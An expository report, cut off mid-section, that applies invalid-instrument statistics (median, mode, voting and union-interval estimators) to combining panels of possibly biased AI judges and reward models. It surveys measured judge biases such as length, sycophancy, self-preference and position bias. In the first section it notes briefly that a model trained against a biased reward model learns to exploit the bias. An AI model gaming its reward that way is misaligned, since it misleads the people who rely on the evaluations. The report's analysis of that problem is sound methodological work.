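# Combining AI judges when some may be biased: what carries over from invalid-instrument methods

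## What is the problem, and what do AI judges have in common with instrumental variables?

Language models now grade much of the work that other language models produce. A model in this role, called an AI judge, reads a question and one or more answers, then returns a score or picks the better answer. Any one judge may have quirks, so evaluators often use a panel of several judges and combine their outputs into one result with a fixed rule. The choice of rule matters little if the judges err at random, but a great deal if some of them lean the same way every time and nobody knows which ones.

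Seven AI judges might score the same answer on a scale from 0 to 10 and return 5.8, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 8.4, 8.5 and 9.0. These scores fit two explanations equally well. The answer may deserve about 6, and three judges overrated it because it is long, flatters the user, or came from a model in their own family. Or it may deserve about 8.5, and the other four judges underrated it because they share a bias against long answers.

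Researchers have measured all of these leanings. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, so a fair judge would call a tie. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer at −0.12. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that three commercial models preferred a sycophantic rewrite roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while human raters preferred it about half the time. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four families of open models and found that each family's judge gave models from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the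 other judges gave them.

Such results do not agree well enough for us to draw up a list of bad judges and drop them. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports family favouritism in Claude and GPT judges and none in Llama judges, but Awuni and colleagues found it in four families, including Llama. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) correlated verdicts with differences in length on ordinary answers. The correlations were below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including the same Llama and Gemini Pro models that Soumik had found strongly favoured padding. The two studies used different items and measures, so they need not contradict each other, but whether a judge counts as biased evidently depends on what it is judging. Better models reduce the problem without removing it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32%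 of a small model's verdicts and 12 to 15% of those from the strongest judges.

Panels have two main uses. In evaluation, their verdicts are combined into win rates and rankings of models. In training, the usual judge is a reward model, which developers train on preference data to give numerical scores. They then train another model to produce answers that score highly. (Below, "judge" includes reward models unless stated otherwise.) A bias that would put the wrong model at the top of a ranking becomes something the new model learns to exploit during training. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced by family.

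### An example from genetics

Statisticians face a similar problem when they study cause and effect. Heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure. Some of that link may come from weight itself, and some from things that affect both, such as diet, income or illness, and no study can measure all of them. Researchers can get around this with an instrumental variable, or instrument, which shifts the exposure (here, weight) and affects the outcome (here, blood pressure) only through that exposure. Genetic variants are popular candidates because children inherit them largely by chance, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatment at random.

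Fall, Hägg and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Adiposity in Cardiometabolic Traits*, used a variant in a gene called *FTO*, with data from 36 cohort studies. Each copy of the weight-raising version was associated with a body mass index (weight in kilograms over height in metres squared) 0.36 units higher and a systolic blood pressure 0.32 mm Hg higher. If the variant affects blood pressure only through weight, each unit of body mass index raises systolic blood pressure by 0.32/0.36 = 0.89 mm Hg. Every instrument gives one such ratio estimate.

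The "if" carries the argument. Lovegrove, Howles and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference in health and disease*, list three conditions. The instrument must be relevant, meaning that it really does shift the exposure. It must have no other route to the outcome. And it must share no hidden cause with the outcome. An instrument that fails either of the last two is invalid, and the ratio then goes wrong in a way that Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, write down exactly for the simple linear case. Let β be the true effect of the exposure, γ<sub>j</sub> the shift that instrument j causes in the exposure, and π<sub>j</sub> whatever reaches the outcome by a forbidden path. The instrument's total association with the outcome is βγ<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>, so its ratio estimate is

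β + π<sub>j</sub>/γ<sub>j</sub>.

If the *FTO* variant also raised blood pressure by 0.10 mm Hg through some mechanism unrelated to weight, the ratio would still be 0.89, but the true effect would be 0.22/0.36, or about 0.61. Weak instruments are dangerous because dividing by a small γ<sub>j</sub> magnifies even a slight violation.

### Why the data cannot settle who is valid

Relevance is easy to test by checking in the data whether carriers of the variant weigh more, but the other two conditions are not easy to test. *Exploring the Developmental Overnutrition Hypothesis Using Parental–Offspring Associations* used mothers' *FTO* variants to ask whether a mother's weight affects how much fat her child carries, and found no effect. The variant was strongly linked to body weight, but nobody then knew how *FTO* influences weight, so the researchers could not rule out a second pathway that cancelled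 a real effect.

Adding more instruments does not solve this problem alone. Ten variants give ten equations, one for each ratio, but there are eleven unknowns, the ten violations and β. If the ratios disagree by more than chance allows, at least one instrument is invalid (or the linear model is wrong), but the disagreement does not show which. If they agree, all ten may be valid, or all ten may be off by the same amount. β is therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would not narrow it to one value without an extra assumption. The best-known such assumption is the majority rule, that more than half of the instruments are valid, whichever they are. Data can sometimes contradict such an assumption, for instance when no group of more than half the ratios agrees, but they cannot confirm it.

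### The correspondence

The seven judges are in the same position. Write q for the quality the answer deserves and b<sub>j</sub> for the bias of judge j. Apart from random noise, the judge's score is

q + b<sub>j</sub>,

which has the same form as the ratio estimate. Seven scores, eight unknowns.

| Instrumental variables | Panel of AI judges |
|---|---|
| Candidate instrument | Judge |
| Effect of the exposure, β | Quality of the answer, q |
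| Ratio estimate, β + π<sub>j</sub>/γ<sub>j</sub> | Score, q + b<sub>j</sub> |
| Invalidity (π<sub>j</sub> is not zero) | Bias (b<sub>j</sub> exceeds a stated tolerance) |
| Unknown set of valid instruments | Unknown set of trusted judges |
| At least k of K candidates valid | At least k of K judges trusted |

The comparison in the fourth row is only approximate. A valid instrument has a violation of exactly zero, a standard that some genetic variants plausibly meet but hardly any judge could. A trusted judge is therefore one whose systematic error lies within a stated tolerance on a stated kind of item. The Soumik and Norman results show why the definition includes the kind of item.

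Relevance also has a counterpart, which the table omits. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would pass every test for length or position bias but would be useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) illustrates this with a thermometer stuck at one reading, and finds that real judges are much better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at noticing relevant ones.

For judges that return yes or no, the counterpart of "one unknown too many" is a theorem. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) consider a panel that labels texts, say as toxic or harmless, and study what can be inferred from the labels about the true share of toxic texts. With no restriction on the judges' errors, any share from 0 to 100% is possible. This is because the judges might produce the same pattern of labels for toxic and harmless texts, and then any mixture of the two would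 generate the observed data. Such a panel would be absurd, but we need knowledge from outside the data to rule it out.

### Mean, median, mode and breakdown

A judge's error consists of noise, which varies by chance and averages out over many readings, and bias, which remains. Norman and colleagues found that two of their judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (reliability above 0.95). Yet when every pair of answers appeared in both orders, the share of wins for the answer in one position differed from 50% by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points. Running such a judge again mostly reproduces the same error.

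The distinction between noise and bias is less sharp for yes-or-no verdicts because, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, noise can bias a simple average. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge randomly misjudges 20% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. On average, it will pass 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the answers, however many it reads.

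Three familiar rules for combining scores treat bias very differently. The mean of the seven scores above is 7.14, which no judge gave and which fits neither explanation of the scores. The median, the middle score when they are ranked, is 6.2. The mode is normally the most common value, but scores rarely repeat exactly, so here it means the centre of the largest cluster, about 6.0. If most of the judges are unbiased, the median and the mode are close to the truth and the mean is not. But if the four low scorers are the biased ones, the median and the mode are further off than the mean.

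Statisticians measure how well such rules resist bad inputs by the breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted inputs an estimator tolerates before its error can become arbitrarily large. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme score can shift it by any amount. The median of seven scores withstands three corrupted ones, and its breakdown point approaches one half as the panel grows. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) apply this analysis to AI judges and propose a relative of the median for panels that score several qualities at once. The corrupted scores they consider include malfunctions as well as matters of taste. When a judge's reply is malformed, the software reading it may record zeros, and on one set of multilingual prompts this happened to the smallest judge 33% of the time.

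The breakdown point is only a rough guide. "Arbitrarily large" applies literally only to scores without limits, such as those many reward models give. On a scale from 0 to 10, one rogue judge in seven can move the mean by at most 10/7, about 1.4 points. An estimate that has not broken down can also still be off. In the example, the three high scores pull the median up to 6.2, the top of the lower group, while the median of the four low scores alone is 6.05.

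### What is open

No published work appears to apply the estimators for invalid instruments to a panel of AI judges, so this report draws the parallel by comparing two separate literatures. The closest methods rely on other assumptions. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine three or more AI measurements, assuming that their errors are independent given the true label and observable features of the text. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, allow hidden causes such as verbosity to influence several judges at once, and separate them from quality statistically. For continuous scores, they must then choose which hidden factor to treat as quality, and by default they choose the strongest. This resembles trusting the largest group, and it fails in the same circumstances, when a shared bias is stronger than the shared signal.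 Chen and colleagues avoid both assumptions and rely on outside calibration of the judges' accuracy.

Some other work uses similar terms but addresses different problems. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) uses instrumental variables to correct errors in AI-generated data, while *Mining Causality* (2024) and *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) use language models to find or vet instruments for ordinary causal studies. In economics, "judge instruments" are court judges, whose differing severity helps researchers estimate the effects of a sentence.

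One of three remaining questions is whether the median and mode rules keep their guarantees when applied to AI judges instead of instruments. Even within statistics, such guarantees can fail when the setting changes. *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (2026) gives a case with several exposures in which three of five instruments are valid, so the majority rule holds, but the effects are still not identified.

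Some methods make a weaker assumption, that at least k of the K candidates are valid. The analyst picks k in advance and gets a range of values. Another question is whether the guarantee for that range holds for a panel of AI judges.

The last question is whether anyone can choose a meaningful k for a panel. Adding three near-copies of a sound judge raises the count of trusted members by three but adds almost no information. Real panels may be similarly redundant. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones.

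## How do median and mode estimators cope with invalid instruments?

The median and mode rules for instruments rest on two equations. Take K candidate instruments Z<sub>1</sub> to Z<sub>K</sub>, an exposure D and an outcome Y, all measured as deviations from their averages. Kang and colleagues set out the linear model as

D = γ<sub>1</sub>Z<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sub>K</sub>Z<sub>K</sub> + δ

Y = βD + π<sub>1</sub>Z<sub>1</sub> + … + π<sub>K</sub>Z<sub>K</sub> + ε.

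The terms δ and ε stand for everything else that affects the exposure and the outcome, respectively. Hidden causes such as diet enter both, so an ordinary regression of Y on D would not recover β. As in the previous section, γ<sub>j</sub> is instrument j's effect on the exposure (never zero here), and π<sub>j</sub> is its violation, which is zero for a valid instrument.

Substituting the first equation into the second removes D. The outcome then depends only on the instruments and on noise unrelated to them, and instrument j has the coefficient

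Γ<sub>j</sub> = βγ<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>.

Ordinary regression can estimate this coefficient, and a regression of D on the instruments estimates γ<sub>j</sub>. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio estimate from the previous section, Γ<sub>j</sub>/γ<sub>j</sub> = β + π<sub>j</sub>/γ<sub>j</sub>. With unlimited data, this ratio equals β for a valid instrument and β plus that instrument's own bias, π<sub>j</sub>/γ<sub>j</sub>, for an invalid one.

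Validity in this sense depends on which other instruments are in the model. An instrument with no forbidden path of its own may be correlated with one that has such a path. With both in the regression, the valid instrument has π<sub>j</sub> = 0, but if the analyst drops the invalid one, the valid one's π<sub>j</sub> becomes nonzero because it absorbs part of the invalid one's effect. Methods that try to separate valid from invalid instruments therefore keep the rejected ones in the regression as control variables.

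### Why a majority is enough

Kang and colleagues credit the majority rule to Han (2008) and to a 2016 paper by Kang and others. The proof is short. Suppose two explanations fit the same coefficients perfectly. One has effect β and a set V of valid instruments, and the other has effect β′ and a set V′. Under the majority rule, each set contains more than half of the K instruments. The two sets must then overlap, since otherwise they would have more than K members between them. Pick any instrument j that belongs to both. It has no forbidden path under either explanation, so

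Γ<sub>j</sub> = βγ<sub>j</sub> and Γ<sub>j</sub> = β′γ<sub>j</sub>.

Because γ<sub>j</sub> is not zero, β = β′. The violations must also agree, since π<sub>j</sub> = Γ<sub>j</sub> − βγ<sub>j</sub> for every instrument. The two explanations are therefore the same, and β is identified.

Having exactly half of the instruments valid is not enough. If four instruments give estimates of 1.0, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.6, either pair could be the valid one.

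Many analysts would rather not assume a majority. The plurality rule asks only that the valid instruments outnumber every group of invalid instruments that share one bias. If I<sub>c</sub> is the group whose ratios all miss the truth by the same non-zero amount c, the rule is

|V| > |I<sub>c</sub>| for every c other than zero,

where the bars mean the number of members. The largest cluster of ratios is then at β. If 40% of the instruments are valid, the rule holds as long as fewer than 40% agree on any single wrong value. A majority always satisfies the plurality rule, because fewer than half of the instruments are left to form a rival group.

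### Five instruments, three outcomes

Suppose the true effect is 1.0 and there is enough data to eliminate noise. Three sets of five instruments give the following results.

| Ratio estimates | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A: 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9 | 1.26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Set B: 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Set C: 1.0, 1.0, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.36 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In set A, three of the five instruments are valid, and both the median and the mode give the true value. In set B, only two are valid. The median is now an invalid instrument's estimate, but the mode is still correct because the three invalid estimates differ from each other, which leaves the two valid estimates at 1.0 as the largest cluster.

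Set C has as many valid instruments as set B, but both rules fail because the ratios from its three invalid instruments happen to agree. The mean is also wrong, though by less. No estimator could recover the true effect from these five ratios alone, since a true effect of 1.6 with two invalid instruments would produce exactly the same data. Set C would also pass the usual check of the majority rule, because that check looks for a cluster containing more than half of the ratios, and set C has one.

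Set B does fail that check, which would warn an analyst not to trust the median.

### Medians in finite samples

Some ratio estimates are far more precise than others, but the simple median, which Han proposed, weights them all equally. Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, developed a weighted version for Mendelian randomization, the use of genetic variants as instruments. Each ratio gets a weight proportional to γ<sub>j</sub>² divided by the squared standard error of the variant's association with the outcome, which is roughly the inverse of the ratio's variance. The analyst sorts the ratios from smallest to largest and gives each a percentile equal to the weight below it plus half its own weight, as a percentage of the total. The estimate is the value interpolated at the 50th percentile. In one of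 their examples with ten variants, the third ratio is at percentile 27.78 and the fourth at 52.78, so the weighted median lies 89% of the way from the third to the fourth.

The weighted median is guaranteed to be consistent if more than half of the weight comes from valid instruments. Suppose three valid instruments carry 15% of the weight each and two invalid ones carry 27.5% each. Most of the instruments are valid, but 55% of the weight comes from invalid ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. If a single instrument carries more than half of the weight, the condition holds only if that instrument is valid.

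Even when the condition holds, invalid instruments still influence the median. Bowden and colleagues give an example with six valid variants and four invalid ones whose ratios all lie above the truth. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth ratios, which are the two highest valid ones. Without the invalid variants, it would be the average of the third and fourth. With unlimited data, the six valid ratios coincide and this makes no difference, but in a finite sample it pulls the estimate upward. Bowden and colleagues suggest limiting this pull by reducing the weight of outlying ratios. They test how far each ratio lies from the overall weighted mean and, if the P-value is below 0.05, multiply the variant's weight by 20 times the P-value. A variant with a P-value of 0.001 keeps 2% of its weight.

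Invalid instruments can bias the weighted median substantially even when most instruments are valid. Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, simulated 30 variants and 100,000 people, with no true effect and with invalid variants that all pushed the estimate in the same direction. A 95% confidence interval should exclude zero in about 5% of such datasets. When 40% of the variants were invalid, so the majority rule still held, the weighted median's interval excluded zero in 51% of datasets.

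### Three ways to look for the largest cluster

The mode takes more steps to estimate than the median, because no two noisy ratios are identical. Hartwig and colleagues place a small bell curve over each ratio, add the curves up, and take the highest point as the estimate. The curves can be equal, or taller for more precise instruments. The mode's breakdown point depends on whether the invalid instruments share a bias, which an analyst seldom knows. If they all share one bias, the mode tolerates just under half of all the instruments being invalid. If each has a different bias, two valid instruments are enough, however many invalid ones there are.

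The estimate depends on the width of the bell curves, called the bandwidth. Narrow curves separate nearby clusters but make the estimate unstable, while wide ones blur valid and invalid instruments together. Applying Hartwig and colleagues' default formula to set B gives a bandwidth of about 0.27 and an estimate of 1.13, because the curve over the invalid 1.4 pulls the peak upward. Halving the bandwidth gives 1.00. In their simulation, the unweighted mode falsely found an effect in 3% of datasets when 40% of the variants were invalid, against 51% for the weighted median. At 60% invalid, the mode's rate rose to 63%. The plurality rule still held, because the biases were drawn from a continuous range and no two invalid variants agreed. The mode failed because many of the wrong ratios were too close to the right ones for the data to separate them.

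Guo, Kang and colleagues use voting to find the cluster in *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2016). They first discard instruments whose effect on the exposure is too weak to measure, then compare the remaining candidates in pairs. Each candidate gets a vote from itself and from every other candidate whose ratio differs from its own by no more than chance would allow. The procedure accepts any instrument with votes from more than half of the candidates, along with those that have the most votes, and estimates β from the accepted instruments by standard methods. With enough data, and if the plurality rule holds, the estimate is as precise as if the valid instruments had been known beforehand.

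Set B again shows how much the result depends on having enough data. Suppose the five ratios are exactly the values listed, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. At the 5% level, with the usual correction for testing several instruments, two ratios count as compatible if they differ by less than about 0.36. The instrument at 1.7 is then compatible with those at 1.4 and 1.9, so it has three votes, including its own. The valid instruments have two votes each, and the procedure returns 1.7. If the standard errors were 0.05, which takes about four times as much data, the three invalid instruments would no longer be compatible with one another, and the valid pair would have the most votes.

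A fixed cut-off also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the data, as Burgess, Zuber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Modal-based estimation via heterogeneity-penalized weighting*. Their alternative, which needs no cut-off or bandwidth, computes an estimate from every subset of two or more variants. It gives large subsets more weight and sharply reduces the weight of subsets whose variants give conflicting estimates. The amount of computation grows quickly, since ten variants have 1,013 such subsets and each additional variant roughly doubles the number.

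Penalised regression, which Kang and others proposed in 2016, treats the violations as unknowns to be estimated along with β. On its own that would be hopeless, with K equations and K + 1 unknowns. The method therefore minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty,

λ(|π<sub>1</sub>| + … + |π<sub>K</sub>|),

which makes each non-zero violation costly and sets many of them to exactly zero. The analyst usually chooses λ by checking how well the fitted model predicts held-out data.

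The approach is closely related to the median. When λ is very small, the fit must be almost perfect, so each π<sub>j</sub> equals Γ<sub>j</sub> − βγ<sub>j</sub>. The method then chooses β to minimise the sum of |Γ<sub>j</sub> − βγ<sub>j</sub>|, and the solution is a median of the ratios, weighted by |γ<sub>j</sub>|. Guo and colleagues note that the penalised estimator needs stricter conditions than identification itself does. It can miss the true β even when the data and the plurality rule together determine it.

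### A comparison of nine methods

Slob and Burgess (2020), in *A comparison of robust Mendelian randomization methods using summary data*, tested nine methods on the same simulated data. They used 10, 30 or 100 variants, of which 30%, 50% or 70% were invalid. They took the associations with the exposure from one sample of 10,000 people and those with the outcome from a separate sample of the same size. The invalid variants' direct effects averaged out to zero in the first scenario and were mostly positive in the second and third. In the third, the invalid variants also acted through a hidden cause of both exposure and outcome. Slob and Burgess generated 10,000 datasets for each combination of settings.

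The table shows the percentage of datasets in which each method found an effect that didn't exist, using 30 variants whose direct effects mostly pushed upward. A sound method should do this in about 5% of datasets.

| Method | Treatment of invalid variants | 30% invalid | 50% invalid | 70% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median | Takes the middle of the weighted ratios | 10.0 | 23.5 | 43.8 |
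| Mode-based estimate | Takes the peak of the smoothed ratios | 4.9 | 13.2 | 45.4 |
| MR-PRESSO | Removes outliers one at a time | 23.0 | 42.4 | 58.4 |
| MR-Robust | Gives outliers less weight | 6.5 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| MR-Lasso | Penalises non-zero direct effects | 5.8 | 13.5 | 34.0 |
| MR-Egger | Estimates one average direct effect | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Contamination mixture | Sorts variants into valid and invalid by likelihood | 6.4 | 8.5 | 14.0 |
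| MR-Mix | Sorts variants into four classes | 7.8 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| MR-RAPS | Models direct effects as a bell curve around zero | 5.1 | 16.0 | 27.3 |

MR-Egger has the steadiest error rate, but its estimates are imprecise. It tolerates a fault in every variant, provided the size of the fault is unrelated to the variant's effect on the exposure. With 50% of variants invalid, however, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.285, about ten times the contamination mixture method's 0.028. Slob and Burgess rank methods by mean squared error, which counts both bias and spread. The contamination mixture method, which relies on the same plurality assumption as the mode estimator, ranked first at 30% and 50% invalid. At 70% invalid, nearly every method did badly.

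More instruments did not help the median. In the hardest scenario, with half the variants invalid, its false-positive rate rose from 38% with 10 variants to 40% with 30 and 62% with 100. Its average error stayed at about 0.07 while the spread of its estimates fell by more than half, so the same error was statistically significant more often. The mode-based estimate's false-positive rate fell over the same range, from 32% to 17% to 12%, because a larger group of valid variants forms a clearer peak.

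These figures probably overstate how well the methods that look for a cluster work. Slob and Burgess drew every direct effect separately from a continuous distribution so, unlike in set C, invalid variants never gave the same wrong answer. The results also depend a good deal on how the data are simulated. MR-Mix did much better in a comparison by its own developers, who simulated data from a model closer to the one it assumes.

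Slob and Burgess also applied all nine methods to real data on body mass index and coronary artery disease, using 94 variants. Eight methods found a harmful effect, while the interval from MR-Mix was too wide to tell. The six methods that flag outliers agreed closely on which variants looked most suspicious, but they flagged very different numbers of them. MR-Robust flagged 2 variants, MR-Lasso 10, the contamination mixture 24 and MR-Mix 45, so the implied number of valid instruments ranged from 49 to 92.

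### When the invalid instruments lean one way

In set B all the invalid ratios lie above the truth, so the right answer is near the bottom of the list and the middle is the wrong place to look. St-Pierre, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mendelian Randomization Estimation using Weighted Quantile Regression*, replace the median with whatever quantile suits the data. The τ-quantile is the value with a share τ of the weight below it, so the median has τ = 0.5. Let q<sub>−</sub> be the share of weight on invalid instruments whose ratios are too low, and q<sub>+</sub> the share on those whose ratios are too high. The τ-quantile converges to the true effect if

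q<sub>−</sub> ≤ τ ≤ 1 − q<sub>+</sub>.

(At the two end points a tie is possible, so it is safer to stay strictly inside.)

This inequality also explains why the median is sometimes correct without a majority of valid instruments. If five instruments give ratios of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8, and only the one at 1.0 is valid, the median is still correct because two of the invalid ratios are too low and two are too high. With a valid majority, the median is correct whichever way the errors fall.

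St-Pierre and colleagues equate their condition with the plurality rule, but it is weaker. In set C, where plurality fails, q<sub>−</sub> is 0 and q<sub>+</sub> is 0.6, and the 0.3-quantile is 1.0, the true effect. The same quantile is correct in sets A and B. But the analyst has to know that τ should be 0.3. If the three agreeing invalid instruments had been at 0.4 instead of 1.6, the 0.3-quantile would have returned 0.4. An analyst who knows whether invalid instruments tend to err high or low, and roughly how common they are, can use that to choose τ. Otherwise the analyst must choose τ from the data, which requires the plurality rule.

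St-Pierre and colleagues fit a sharply peaked, lopsided distribution to the ratios and set τ from the direction and degree of its lopsidedness. They tested the method on 50 simulated variants, 60% of them invalid but with faults too small to detect easily. It found a non-existent effect in 5.9% to 7.2% of datasets. In simulations where invalid variants also acted through a hidden cause, which tilts their biases in one direction, only one other practical method controlled its error rate. With 100 variants, that method took nearly 120 times as long as theirs.

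Five ratios are too few for a fair test, but they show what can go wrong. With equal weights, the fitting routine starts from the median. For set B it stays there and returns 1.4, because the mean and the median are equal and the formula for τ detects no skew. For set C the routine moves towards higher quantiles, but the estimate stays at 1.6. In real data on resting heart rate and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), with 104 variants, the fitted τ was 0.42. The estimated relative risk was 0.80 per standard deviation of heart rate, compared with 0.83 from the weighted median. St-Pierre and colleagues suspect that these variants fall into several clusters with different biology, which would cast doubt on the plurality rule itself.

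### Confidence intervals after selection

Finding a good estimate is easier than stating how uncertain it is. Kang and colleagues report that neither the simple median nor the original penalised estimator comes with a guaranteed confidence interval. Voting provides one, but its guarantee assumes that the procedure has sorted the instruments correctly. The procedure can easily classify a mildly invalid instrument as valid, and the interval then doesn't account for the mistake.

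Guo (2021), in *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments*, calls an instrument "locally invalid" when its bias is too small to detect with the sample at hand. In his example, ten equally strong instruments estimate a true effect of 1. Four are valid, four have large and differing biases, and two share a bias that can be varied. The plurality rule holds because the four valid instruments outnumber the two that share a bias. When the shared bias is 0.1, the procedure often accepts those two along with the four valid ones, which shifts the average by about 0.03. Going from 500 to 2,000 observations halves the standard error but leaves the shift in place, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true effect less often. Detecting the two faulty instruments would take far more data, since reliable detection in this example needs a bias of about 0.96 with 500 observations and 0.53 with 2,000.

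For each possible effect β, Guo's solution counts the instruments compatible with that value, meaning those for which Γ<sub>j</sub> − βγ<sub>j</sub> is within sampling error of zero. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest β compatible with more than half of the instruments. A doubtful instrument may count towards some values and not others, so the analyst doesn't have to make a final decision about whether it is valid. In an example with six valid instruments out of ten, 2,000 observations and a true effect of 1, this "searching" interval ran from 0.914 to 1.112. If no β is compatible with more than half of the instruments, the interval is empty, which indicates that the majority rule has failed.

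Searching intervals tend to be wide because they allow for an error in any of the instruments. Guo shortens them by "sampling", which redraws the estimated coefficients many times (1,000 by default) from their error distribution and applies a much stricter compatibility test to each draw. Most draws may then give an empty interval, but some will lie very close to the true coefficients, and the final interval spans all the non-empty ones. It is still wider than the interval from voting, as it should be if the voting interval is too narrow. Another approach takes the union of intervals from many subsets of instruments, but the analyst must state in advance how many instruments are valid, an assumption the next section examines.

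### One effect, one exposure, separate faults

All of these methods assume that the valid instruments estimate the same effect. Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations*, explain why they might not. Variants affect body weight through different biological mechanisms, some acting from early childhood and others from adolescence. A variant that raises weight for longer may do more damage per unit of adult weight. Its ratio will then differ from the others even though it has no forbidden path. There is then no single β to estimate, and the mode gives the effect of whichever mechanism has the most variants. When Burgess, Zuber and colleagues studied inflammation and heart disease, their method found one group of variants suggesting that inflammation raises the risk and another suggesting that it lowers it, which they took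 as a sign of two mechanisms. In such cases their confidence interval can split into separate pieces, which is more informative than an average of the two effects.

The majority argument also depends on there being just one exposure. *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* uses geometry to explain the case mentioned in the previous section, where three of five instruments are valid but the effects are still not identified. With two exposures, such as weight and cholesterol, each instrument gives one equation in two unknowns, which is a line on a graph with one effect on each axis. The lines from the three valid instruments cross at the true pair of effects. The lines from the two invalid instruments cross somewhere else, and one of the valid lines may pass through that point too. Three lines then meet at each point, so counting lines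 cannot show which point is the true one.

Suppose there are K instruments and d exposures, and any d of the valid instruments together determine the true answer. A false answer can then satisfy at most d − 1 of the valid instruments, plus all of the invalid ones. The true answer is therefore guaranteed to satisfy more instruments than any false one if more than (K + d − 1)/2 instruments are valid. With one exposure, this is the ordinary majority rule, which requires more than half of the instruments to be valid. With five instruments and two exposures, the threshold is 3, so at least four must be valid.

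The most serious limit of these estimators is that they cope poorly with faults that instruments share. According to the 2023 guidelines of Burgess and colleagues, robust methods work better against sporadic faults, which affect particular variants, than against systematic ones, which affect them all. Ancestry can cause systematic faults. If a population contains groups that differ both in their genes and in their diet or income, many variants will be associated with the outcome for reasons unrelated to the exposure. Parents can have a similar effect, because the genes they pass to a child also shape the home the child grows up in. Smaller groups of variants can share faults too. Variants in the same region of the genome are likely to be all valid or all invalid, so ten of them may provide no more evidence about validity than one.

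Suppose a systematic fault adds the same bias c to every ratio. All K instruments then agree on β + c, each instrument votes for all the others, and outlier tests flag nothing. Deleting instruments that disagree can create a milder form of this false agreement. The guidelines warn that removing many variants because their estimates differ may leave a group that is misleadingly consistent and an interval that is too narrow. They consider removal better justified when researchers have identified the other pathway through which a variant acts, which requires evidence beyond the ratios.

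## What does it mean to assume in advance that at least k of K instruments are valid?

The majority and plurality rules compare the number of valid instruments with the number of invalid ones. An analyst can instead choose a number k and assume that at least k of the K candidates are valid, without saying which. Setting k = K gives the traditional analysis, in which every instrument must be valid. Setting k to the first whole number above K/2 gives the majority rule, and k = 1 is the weakest assumption.

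Two methods take k as an input. One checks every possible set of k valid instruments and reports all the effects those sets allow. The other multiplies instruments together to make new ones and gives a single estimate.

### Trying every set of k instruments

If the analyst knew which instruments were valid, standard methods would give a 95% confidence interval for β. For cases where the analyst doesn't know, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments*, compute an interval for every possible choice of k instruments, treating those k as valid and the other K − k as control variables. With K = 10 and k = 6, this gives 210 intervals. The union interval contains every value that appears in at least one of them.

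The union of the 210 intervals covers the true effect, β, at least 95% of the time, even though most of the intervals may be wrong. If at least k instruments are valid, then at least one of the sets contains only valid instruments. Nobody knows which set that is, but its interval contains β in 95% of samples, and the union includes that interval. Computing 210 intervals requires no statistical correction, because only one of them has to contain β. Sets larger than k are also unnecessary, because even if eight instruments are valid, some sets of six contain only valid ones.

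The drawback is that the resulting interval is wide. In set A from the previous section, the ratio estimates are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9, and the true effect is 1.0. If the instruments are uncorrelated and equally strong, and there is enough data to eliminate noise, two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable method, shrinks each interval to a single point, the average of its k ratios.

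| k | Sets of k instruments | Lowest to highest average | Values on which k ratios agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.26 | None |
| 4 | 5 | 1.10 to 1.33 | None |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 to 1.43 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 to 1.65 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 to 1.90 | 1.0, 1.4, 1.9 |

Only three of the instruments are valid, so the assumption is false for k = 5 and k = 4, and those ranges miss the true effect. For k = 3 and below, the range includes the true effect but widens as k falls, because the average of two extreme ratios can be more extreme than the average of three. With real data, the range also widens because each interval uses fewer instruments and is less precise. The number of sets matters less, since there are only five at k = 1, where the range is widest.

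### Discarding sets that contradict themselves

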